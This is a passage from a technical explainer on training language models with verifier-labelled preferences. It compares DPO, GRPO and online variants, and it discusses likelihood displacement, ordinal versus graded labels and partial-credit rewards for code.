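Probabilities add up to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, some other response gains it. In the pen problem, suppose the model gives the sound solution S1 30% of the time, S2, which has a slip in its last line, 30% of the time, and S4, which just adds the numbers, 40% of the time. The developer trains the model to prefer S1 over S2, and S1's log-probability falls by 1 while S2's falls by 4. The probabilities are now 11% for S1, 0.5% for S2, and 88% for S4. The loss has fallen, but the pass rate has also dropped, from 30% to 11%.

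Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call such a fall in the winner's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. If a differently worded sound solution had gained the probability instead of S4, the pass rate would have risen. A falling log-probability for one right response is therefore a warning sign, but only an accuracy test can show whether the model got worse.

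### Which pairs push the right answer down

The two pushes are equal, but they act on shared parameters, so each also moves the other response. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the score-gradients of winner and loser, $\eta$ as a small step size and $c = \beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, one step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - s_w\!\cdot s_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(s_w\!\cdot s_l - \lVert s_l\rVert^2\big)$$

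Subtracting the second from the first shows that the margin grows by $\eta c\lVert s_w - s_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the winner still loses probability whenever $s_w\!\cdot s_l$ exceeds $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$, which happens when the two score-gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. The pair format does not cause this problem, since GRPO's step on a group of one right and one wrong response has the same direction and can lower the right response's probability in the same way.

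Razin and colleagues derived a similar condition from a model's *hidden embeddings*, the vectors that the network computes after reading each successive part of a response. Their score takes the sum of these vectors for the winner and the sum for the loser, and has the same form as the condition above:

$$\Big(\sum_k \mathbf{h}^{w}_{k}\Big)\!\cdot\!\Big(\sum_{k'} \mathbf{h}^{l}_{k'}\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{w}_{k}\Big\rVert^2$$

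The derivation simplifies by treating the embeddings as parameters that training can change freely, so the paper also tests the score on real models. The pairs in a chat data set were sorted by score, and models were trained on five subsets of 512 pairs each. Winners lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring subsets. In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner. Almost any two embeddings in current models have a positive product, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to the score.

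In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-token replies and still found displacement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so the difference between those representations can point in a direction largely unrelated to saying no.

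The 2024 Smaug paper by Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues also sorted their data by edit distance and found that it did not predict which winners would lose probability. But they used chat data, and a right and a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem can differ by far fewer edits than two chat replies.

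S1 and S2, for example, both begin by finding that 12 pens cost £8. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the shared opening adds the same amount to both and cancels out of the margin. DPO therefore doesn't directly change the opening's probability, and its loss doesn't counteract side effects that make the opening less likely. In a GRPO group of two, the opening receives advantages of +1 and −1, which also cancel. With more responses, either method can make the opening more likely if it appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones.

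The most harmful case that Razin and colleagues found involved pairs that a verifier would not produce. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the winner. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of two refusals, or of two responses that complied, tended to have higher scores than mixed pairs. A data set built from a verifier's results drops such ties, which loses information about correctness but removes many of the riskiest pairs.

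### Labels that never disagree

$\beta$ is meant to keep the trained model close to the reference model, but it does this less effectively when the labels come from a verifier, because a verifier always labels a given pair the same way. Azar and colleagues made this argument in the 2023 paper that introduced IPO, an alternative loss.

Suppose people compare the same two responses many times and choose the first in 73% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the responses' scores differ by 1. Averaged over those judgements, the DPO loss is lowest at $\beta m = 1$, which is a margin of $m = 10$ when $\beta = 0.1$. A wider margin raises the loss because 27% of the judgements went the other way. If a verifier labels the pair instead, it puts the right response first every time. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.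 In the limit, the wrong response has zero probability however large $\beta$ is, and the right one can have any positive probability.

Reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference, does have a finite target. A right response earns 1 more than a wrong one, so the formula for the best policy gives a margin of exactly $1/\beta$, again 10. IPO gives the pairwise loss a finite target by penalising the squared distance between the margin and a chosen value. That limits the gap between the two responses, but both can still become less likely, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

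Training stops long before the margin becomes infinite, and the shrinking weight slows it as the margin grows. At $\beta m = 10$ the weight is about 0.00005. Lin and Han (2026) argue in *Surgical Post-Training* that this kind of slowdown protects a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the score from 83.0 to 80.0, while DPO, which used the same solutions as winners, raised it to 84.7. So the reference model can still restrain DPO over a training run of normal length, even though it doesn't limit where training would eventually end.

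### Raising the right answer directly

If the loss ignores the level of the right response, one remedy is to add a term that rewards it. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the winner's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new term's push on a winner of 200 tokens is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial push of 0.05. But it stays constant while DPO's push fades, and it becomes the stronger of the two once the margin passes about 29.

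The experiment used Llama-2-70B-chat, which solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems before training. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8%, and one round with the extra term raised it to 73.1%. The margin widened in both runs, but the winners' log-probability fell under plain DPO and rose with the extra term. This is good evidence that displacement was doing harm, because both runs used the same pairs and starting model, and accuracy was higher in the run where the winners' probability rose.

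Raising the probability of right solutions was not enough. Fine-tuning on the winners alone reached 65.2%, but it raised the losers' log-probability almost as much as the winners'. Starting DPO from a model already fine-tuned on the winners did not help either, and gave 60.3%. The best result required training that keeps pushing up the probability of right solutions and also pushes down the probability of wrong ones.

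Lin and Han go further and argue that relative ranking is the wrong objective for answers that are objectively right or wrong. In creative writing it may be enough for one response to be better than another, they reason, but a right solution should become more likely and a wrong one less likely. They replace the DPO loss with the binary classification loss, using $\beta h_\theta$ as the score:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

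This is the same loss that comes from comparing each response with an imaginary one whose score is fixed at zero, but applied to the policy instead of a separate verifier model. Each response has its own weight. Suppose the winner's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the loser's by 60. DPO's weight is then only 0.007, so it barely pushes the winner back up. The binary loss still gives the winner a weight of 0.73.

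Lin and Han built their pairs by collecting wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and having a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct them with as few edits as possible. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with each loss.

| Training on the corrected solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| DPO | 46.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the right solutions | 50.5 |
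| Binary loss | 51.5 |
| Binary loss with a moving threshold | 52.1 |

The winners' probability stopped growing late in training while the losers' dropped sharply, so DPO's failure here was not a large displacement. The data also put DPO at a disadvantage. The two solutions in a pair shared most of their text, so much of it cancelled out of the margin. The corrections came from a stronger model, which favours any method that imitates the winner. Ordinary fine-tuning beat DPO by 3.6 points without using the wrong solutions. When a model writes both responses itself, it can already produce the winner and has less to gain from imitation.

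The most accurate version of the binary loss also complicates the argument against relative ranking. It compares each score with a running average over all recent responses, so if every score fell by the same amount, the average would fall too and the loss would not change. Like DPO, this version doesn't constrain the absolute level of the scores, so its advantage over DPO must come from something else, perhaps the separate weights for winner and loser. GRPO also judges responses relative to one another, and in Lin and Han's comparison it reached 36.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.0% for their method. The results support the binary loss for learning from another model's corrections, but not the general claim that ranking is unsuitable for checkable answers.

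### The same loss on fresh responses

In the example with S1, S2 and S4, DPO went wrong because S4 gained probability without appearing in a pair. If the developer now sampled new responses, S4 would make up more than 99% of the wrong ones and would almost always be the loser in the next pairs. Training on those pairs would correct the error, but an offline data set does not include them. The algebra of the previous section also shows why pairs should come from the current policy. At the start of training, when they do, the average DPO step on randomly drawn right–wrong pairs raises the log-odds of success, even if it lowers the probability of a particular right response. That guarantee no longer holds once training moves the policy away from the model that generated the pairs.

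The 2024 work with the extra likelihood term also contained evidence that training on responses from the updated model helps. After one round of training, GSM8K accuracy was 73.1%. Doubling the number of pairs from the original model raised it to 74.8%, while adding a second round with pairs from the newly trained model raised it from 73.1% to 78.0%. Two more rounds brought it to 81.6%, with smaller gains each time.

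Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect more cleanly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used the same verifier in every run. For DPO, they picked one right and one wrong response to each problem at random and skipped problems without both. The model that generated responses received the latest parameters after every update in the online runs, after every 10 or 100 updates in the "semi-online" runs, and never in the offline runs.

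| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement. Online DPO gained the other 5 points with the same pairwise loss. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either result. For this model and task, reducing the verifier's results to one pair per problem did not measurably hurt performance as long as the responses were recent, and refreshing them every 100 updates was enough.

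DPO with one pair per problem gives equal weight to every problem that has both right and wrong sampled answers. GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty, but the two methods reached similar accuracy. Neither averaging the DPO loss over all right–wrong pairs in a group nor combining the DPO loss with GRPO made much difference.

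Adding a likelihood term for the winners did not improve the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the winners' log-probability not falling much in those runs. The earlier gain of 11 points came from DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The two results suggest that fresh responses and the likelihood term can partly substitute for each other, although the models and problems also differed.

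This is not a pure test of sampling. The online runs could also refresh the reference model along with the generator, and without that refresh, responses sometimes became very short and the verifier's reward fell. DPO also tended to diverge suddenly until the researchers raised a stabilising constant in the optimiser. A developer who switches a standard offline recipe to fresh responses may therefore not match GRPO at the first attempt.

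Wang and colleagues offer another reason why the source of the responses may matter. At successive points in training, they measured whether the raising and lowering parts of an update moved the model towards the responses it would eventually give. In DPO on a fixed set of chat pairs, the raising part led towards those responses on familiar kinds of prompt. On prompts from a related data set, the lowering part took over later in training. In PPO and GRPO, the lowering part worked against the raising part, which they interpret as keeping the model exploring alternatives. Their DPO and GRPO experiments also used different tasks, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference.

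### A gap that shrinks with model size

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, found a less favourable result for DPO. They trained models to judge code rather than write it. Given two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test, a model had to identify that one by reasoning, without running any of them. Averaged over four test sets, offline DPO scored 23.3 points below online GRPO for 1.5-billion-parameter models and 6.7 points below it for 14-billion-parameter models.

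The small model's result mostly reflects formatting failures. GRPO reached 44.4%, which puts DPO's accuracy at about 21%, well below the 32% expected from guessing. Only 43% of the DPO model's outputs contained a verdict that a program could read, and every unreadable output counted as wrong. Together, the 21% and 43% figures suggest that about half of the readable verdicts were right. A shift of probability to responses outside the pairs could produce unreadable outputs, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this displacement. GRPO's reward also directly discouraged formatting failures by subtracting a point for each response that broke the format.

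At 14 billion parameters, DPO produced readable verdicts, so the comparison is more informative. GRPO reached 80.5% and DPO about 73.9%. A third version used GRPO's update but generated responses in large batches and made several updates on each batch, so some responses were slightly out of date. It reached 75.3%. With the same update, older responses therefore lowered the score by 5.2 points, most of the gap between GRPO and DPO. The pairwise loss may account for some of the remainder, but the size of its effect is unknown because the study did not include an online DPO run.

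Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that their result conflicts with that of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose semi-online runs showed no loss. They suggest the results differ because their own models write long reasoning before the verdict and their GRPO recipe includes later improvements. The task may matter too, since Lanchantin's models were trained to solve problems and Venkatkrishna's to judge solutions. The gap between DPO and GRPO also depended on which wrong programs the models had to judge. When those programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests and closely resembled the right one, the large DPO model scored 67.6% and the GRPO model 66.8%. DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step, including the compute needed to create its pairs, so a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable at that size.

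### Why learning to check first can help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, the older two-stage method, which trains a separate reward model first, produces the same policy as training on the pairs directly. The conditions are that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring functions, and that training finds the best solution at each stage. Neither the reward model nor sampling from the policy adds information beyond what the pairs contain.

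The two-stage route did better in practice. In one experiment, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used human preferences to train a small Pythia model to summarise text, and GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against human-written ones. Two passes of offline DPO gave a win rate of 52.2%, while one pass of offline DPO followed by one of online DPO gave 59.3%. The labels for the online pass came from a reward model trained on the same human preferences. Both runs used the same loss and the same number of updates.

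Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap between generating and verifying. For many problems, a rule that recognises a good response is simpler than one that produces it, and neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. The first stage therefore learns a fairly good checker from limited data. The second stage only has to search the policies that are best according to some simple checker, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

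If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the online stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A perfect checker would have to know the reference text, and a model that knew it could write it out. The online stage gave no improvement, with a score of 0.352 against 0.354. Both results fit the prediction, but each experiment also changed the task in other ways, and the tests covered only summarisation with a small model.

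For mathematics with known answers, a program can serve as the simple checker, and it is more accurate than a learned one. It also adds information, because each new response it checks gets a ground-truth label that an offline data set lacks. The advantage of online DPO in the mathematics experiments may therefore come from those extra labels, from the ease of learning with a checker, or from both. One could separate these explanations by scoring the new responses with a reward model trained only on the offline labels. If the advantage remained, the extra labels could not explain it.

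In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when the two models differ in what they can express, first assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| What the models can represent | Which route gives the better policy |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | Two-stage training is at least as good |
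| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

A reliable verifier supplies the true reward, so only the first two rows apply to training directly on its results. In the second row, a reward-based method can search for the best policy the model can represent, whereas DPO fits the preferences and may settle on a worse one. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which even online DPO cannot match the reward-based method. In a small experiment, they also froze half the layers of a GPT-2 policy and found that reinforcement learning with the exact reward outperformed online DPO.

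With limited data, the methods can perform differently even when both models are expressive enough. A reward model only needs to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token and so must in effect learn how every partial response is likely to turn out. In the pen problem, a checker compares the last number with 6, but a policy has to learn that dividing 12 by 3 is a useful first step. Shi and colleagues prove a difference for a simplified task with two-token responses, in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If 50 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are about 460 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

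These theorems assume preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite scores, so the worse response sometimes wins. A verifier's labels correspond to an extremely large difference in scores. That is unlikely to help DPO, because Shi and colleagues also show that the online DPO objective can drift further from the true goal as the reward scale grows. Their experiments with three reward scales were consistent with this. Yet online DPO matched GRPO in the mathematics experiments, where every label came from a verifier, so the theoretical disadvantage can be too small to notice. The shrinking gap in code judging fits the table's second row, since a larger model should come closer to representing the best policy. But the gap could equally be shrinking because larger models are better at keeping to the required format and handling old responses. Running online DPO at each model size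 would help distinguish these explanations.

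## Partial credit: how much better, and better on which problems

Suppose a model writes three programs for an exercise with ten tests, and the programs pass 10, 9 and 0 of them. Comparing the programs by tests passed gives three pairs, in which the first program beats the other two and the second beats the third. Three programs that pass 10, 1 and 0 tests give the same pairs. *Ordinal* information is which response is better, while *cardinal* information is how good each response is on a common scale, such as the share of tests it passes. The two sets of programs have the same ordinal information, even though the middle program is nearly right in the first set and nearly worthless in the second.

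The difference affects training from the first update. The table gives the push on each program, in the order 10, middle, 0. This is the advantage for GRPO and, for DPO, the number of pairs the program wins minus the number it loses, which sets the first step when the developer trains on all three pairs.

| Training signal | Programs passing 10, 9 and 0 tests | Programs passing 10, 1 and 0 tests |
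|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the share of tests passed | +0.82, +0.59, −1.41 | +1.41, −0.59, −0.82 |
| GRPO on all-or-nothing reward | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| DPO on all three pairs | +2, 0, −2 | +2, 0, −2 |

When the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO makes the 9-test program more likely and the 1-test program less likely. DPO initially does neither, because each is the middle program in its set and wins one pair and loses one. An all-or-nothing reward counts both as failures. A developer can therefore lose partial credit either by reducing test counts to pass or fail before forming any pairs, or by turning the counts into pairs.

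### Reading the size of a gap from disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model offers a way to recover sizes from labels that are individually only ordinal. If judges prefer one response to another in a share $p$ of comparisons, the model puts the gap between their scores at

$$s_1 - s_2 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If judges agree 73% of the time, for example, the gap is 1. The size of the gap comes entirely from the noise in the labels. If judges disagree more often about close calls than about clear ones, we can infer how close each call was from how often they disagree.

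Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that this works for human labels. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Agreement is close to 100% in both cases, so the model assigns similar gaps to errors of very different importance. Preference data sets also tend to compare each pair of responses only once, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly make up for that by pooling similar pairs, but pooling can't separate the spelling mistake from the medical one if people are equally unanimous about both.

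A deterministic verifier removes the noise altogether. Agreement is always 100%, whether the losing program passes nine tests or none, and no finite gap minimises the loss. The gap that a developer actually gets therefore depends on when training stops. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a single gap $z$, starting at zero, at the rate $\sigma(-z)$, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss. After training time $t$, the gap satisfies

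$$z + e^{z} = t + 1$$

The score gap $z$ reaches 2.2 at $t = 10$, 4.6 at $t = 100$ and 6.9 at $t = 1{,}000$. Adding a penalty of $\lambda z^2/2$ to the loss stops the growth at 1.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$. None of these numbers depends on how many tests the losing program passed.

In a real network the score gaps would still vary from pair to pair, because some pairs are easier for the network to separate than others. A program that fails every test may look less like a correct one than a program that fails a single test, and so get a lower score. But the gap measures how easily the network can tell the programs apart rather than how many tests each one fails, and a one-character bug can make a program fail every test.

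### When one strategy has to serve many prompts

How much better one response is than another wouldn't matter if a model could learn a separate choice for every prompt, since a developer wants the best response to each prompt and a ranking identifies it. An impossibility argument from 2025 assumes that a model can't do this, and then uses voting theory.

In this argument, post-training is a choice among strategies that a model already acquired in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking every step. The model has a limited ability to tell prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for many of them. The prompts are therefore like voters who rank the strategies by how well each works for them, with one strategy chosen for the whole group. The developer wants the highest total benefit across all the prompts, but the training data contain only the rankings.

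In this example of what can go wrong, strategies A and B each specialise in one kind of exercise, while C does fairly well on both. The numbers are tests passed out of ten.

| Strategy | On 60% of prompts | On the other 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

C passes by far the most tests on average, though it isn't the best strategy on any prompt. A beats both B and C on the same 60% of prompts. If every pair of strategies is compared equally often, fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each strategy ranks them by total wins, so A comes first. A model that adopts A passes 6 tests on average, instead of the 9 it would pass with C.

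Now suppose C passes only 1 test on every prompt instead of 9. All the rankings stay the same, but A is now the right choice. A training method that uses only rankings gives the same result in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. Choosing between the strategies at random can reduce the error but not remove it. The mix with the best guarantee uses C two-sevenths of the time and A otherwise, and it achieves 76% of the best possible average in either situation.

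With many strategies, the loss can be much larger. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any method that trains only on rankings, there is an objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$. The theorem assumes far more prompts than strategies or internal categories of prompt. It holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons of fresh responses, so neither more data nor online sampling would prevent this loss.

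The proof divides the prompts into $k$ groups that the model can't distinguish, each with a different favourite strategy. Any method must give at least one of the $k$ favourites a probability of $1/k$ or less. The rankings are consistent with that group gaining 1 from its favourite and almost nothing from any other strategy, while every other group gains about $1/m$ from each strategy. The best model uses that favourite on every prompt and gains at least about $1/k$ per prompt, while the trained model gains at most about $1/k^2 + 1/m$. Setting $k = \sqrt{m}$ makes the ratio of the best model's gain to the trained model's about $\sqrt{m}/2$. With 100 strategies and 10 groups, the exact averages are 0.109 and 0.019, a factor of nearly six.

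A companion theorem covers noisy preferences, in which a strategy with benefit $u_1$ beats one with benefit $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. The loss can then be of order $m$. Win frequencies reveal the ratio of two benefits on a prompt but not their size. For example, the better strategy wins 90% of the time whether the benefits are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. The $\sqrt{m}$ result holds even if the benefits on each prompt add up to one, whereas the noisy case lets the total be far larger on some prompts than on others, so the larger bound doesn't mean that noise does harm.

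The usual Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic function of the difference in scores, avoids this second problem if it describes the judges correctly. The judges' level of agreement then determines the difference between two benefits on the same prompt. These differences are enough to choose a strategy, because adding a constant to every score on a prompt raises every strategy's total equally. The freedom to shift scores is therefore harmless here, although it prevents a reward model from rejecting a whole group. But the logistic form is an assumption about the judges, and the rankings from a noiseless verifier violate it.

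Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar conclusion without voting theory. They prove that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of achievable models. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two responses by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, although the first model's improvement is worth 250 times as much as both style improvements combined.

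### How far the impossibility reaches

Nobody has counted the strategies in a language model or measured how finely it can match them to prompts, so $\sqrt{m}$ doesn't predict the loss in any actual training run. The theorem also describes a worst case, with benefits chosen to make the method fail. How much it matters in practice depends on whether models do better on some prompts at the expense of others.

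There is some evidence that they do. DeepSeek-R1 often rechecks its work on mathematics and logic problems, and another model classified most of these rechecks as serving no purpose. This looks like a general habit that R1 applies without much regard to the problem, although a check may seem pointless only after it has found nothing. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the average fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Conflicts between prompts would produce this pattern, but so would mislabelled examples or overfitting.

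The argument loses its grip when success is binary and the data include ties. Suppose strategy A solves a problem with probability $p_A$ and strategy B with probability $p_B$. If one response from each goes to a verifier, A wins with probability $p_A(1-p_B)$ and loses with probability $p_B(1-p_A)$. The difference is

$$p_A(1-p_B) - p_B(1-p_A) = p_A - p_B$$

When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, every win is worth the same, so wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons including ties, equal the difference in pass rates. Averaging this over prompts gives the difference in overall accuracy, which is the cardinal quantity the developer wants.

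Dropping the ties changes the scale, because only the ratio of wins to losses remains. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two strategies' log-odds of success, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with the log-odds as the score. The verifier's verdicts are still consistent, and the noise comes from sampling different responses. A developer can't distinguish a lead of 2% to 1% from a lead of 67% to 50% without also knowing how many comparisons ended in a tie. The two leads also look the same in training on one pair per prompt.

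The problem returns in full if a judge must choose a winner when both answers are right or both are wrong. A careful strategy might solve 90% of problems and a quick one 80%, all of which the careful one also solves. The two then tie on 90% of problems (80% both right, 10% both wrong), and a judge who breaks ties in favour of the shorter response prefers the quick strategy on all of them. Breaking ties against visible backtracking would have the same effect. For mathematics with known answers, leaving ties as ties therefore protects accuracy more than any finer grading could.

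### What ties, grades and margins restore

Ties help less when quality comes in degrees. They distinguish equal responses from unequal ones, but a response that passes one more test than its rival still gets the same label as one that passes ten more. Graded preferences also record roughly how large the gap is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often collect such grades and then waste them. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, but the developers merged the top two grades and discarded the other two.

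Liu and colleagues propose to read each grade as the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Slightly better" becomes 75%, and a tie becomes 50%. With $Z$ for this share, the loss on a pair is

$$-Z \log\sigma(s_1 - s_2) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(s_2 - s_1)$$

The loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{Z}{1-Z}$, which is 1.1 for "slightly better" and zero for a tie. In experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, and so did including some tied pairs in a training set of fixed size. According to the theory behind the method, this is because training needs less data. If labels on any scale average out to the true share of the population that prefers a response, binary and graded labels have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model. Grades of this kind estimate agreement more efficiently, but they don't distinguish the spelling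 mistake from the medical one if everybody agrees about both.

A verifier that counts passed tests can supply a better $Z$, because the counts measure how much better one program is than another. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of tests that two programs pass, and set $Z = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. A program that passes all ten tests then gets a label of 52.5% against one that passes nine, and 73.1% against one that passes none. The loss is lowest when the score gap equals the difference in shares. These labels in effect restore the noise that the Bradley–Terry model needs to represent the size of a difference.

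*Margin losses* build the size into the objective instead. ODPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts an offset $\delta$ inside the logistic function, giving $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \delta)$, where $m$ is the margin between winner and loser. A larger offset makes training push harder on pairs with a large difference in quality. With labels that never disagree, though, the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows, so the offset changes how fast pairs separate without fixing where they end up. A squared loss like IPO's does set an end point, and the developer can choose a different one for each pair:

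$$\big(\beta m - w\big)^2$$

Here $w$ is the measured difference in quality. If $\beta = 0.1$ and quality is the share of tests passed, the target margin is 1 for a pair of programs passing ten and nine tests, and 10 for a pair passing ten and none. Reinforcement learning on the same reward, with the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, would aim for the same margins. This loss still uses only differences, so it treats a pair passing nine and eight tests the same as a pair passing two and one.

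Whitfill and Slocum note that ODPO and REBEL, an earlier method with this squared form, took the sizes from a reward model fitted to ordinal labels. Any error in inferring size from disagreement carries over. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labellers valued more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair, valued at 6.34, one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other contained only an error message. The responses in a pair valued at 0.13 differed mainly in formality.

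On held-out pairs, a model trained on these values predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. Much of this gap is expected, since only the first model had trained on such values. Training on them also improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judges responses to open-ended requests. No one actually paid any money, so the values are only stated judgments of importance.

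The voting argument suggests that a limited amount of such data could be enough. Acceptable Range Voting, a known voting rule, combines rankings with about $\log^2 m$ numerical ratings per voter, where $m$ is the number of strategies and each voter is a prompt. It keeps the loss within a constant factor regardless of $m$. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples the number of ratings per prompt. If a task has tests, there is no need to limit the number of ratings, because running the tests already produces a number for every program.

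### Does partial credit improve training?

All of this assumes that it is useful to measure how much better one answer is than another. Developers can check this directly with code, by scoring the same programs either by the share of tests passed or by whether they pass every test. Partial credit is attractive because when every program in a group fails, the all-or-nothing rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them, but the shares usually still differ.

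*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with each reward for 768 updates, sampling 16 programs for each of 64 problems per update. It used GRPO and, for one model, RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 403 test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

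| Model and update rule | Pass@1 (%), all-or-nothing | Pass@1 (%), share of tests | Pass@16 (%), all-or-nothing | Pass@16 (%), share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

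Partial credit sped up learning early in the first of these comparisons, but the lead disappeared. By the end it had made little difference to pass@1 in three of the four rows and lowered it by 2.2 points in the other. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower every time. Starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training gave about the same result as using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

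A lack of gradations does not explain why the graded reward failed, since 77.5% of the groups with any variation in reward had at least three different values. To see where the updates led, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed, applied one GRPO update based on the shares, and measured the change in the probability of a correct solution written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The change was close to zero, but it was clearly more positive when they added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group.

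R1 sorted the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those with a deeper fault, such as the wrong algorithm or an excessive running time. Both kinds were present for 318 problems. In 36.5% of these, the highest-scoring program with a deep fault passed more tests than the highest-scoring repairable one. On one matrix problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program much closer to the correct solution failed them all because of a logical slip. The 36.5% is a rough figure, since R1 judged closeness by comparison with a single reference solution, and a program with a different algorithm can also be on the right track. Still, test counts can rank two programs in the wrong order as well as misstate the gap between them, and preference pairs built from those counts would repeat the wrong order. In the matrix example, the brute-force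 program would be preferred.

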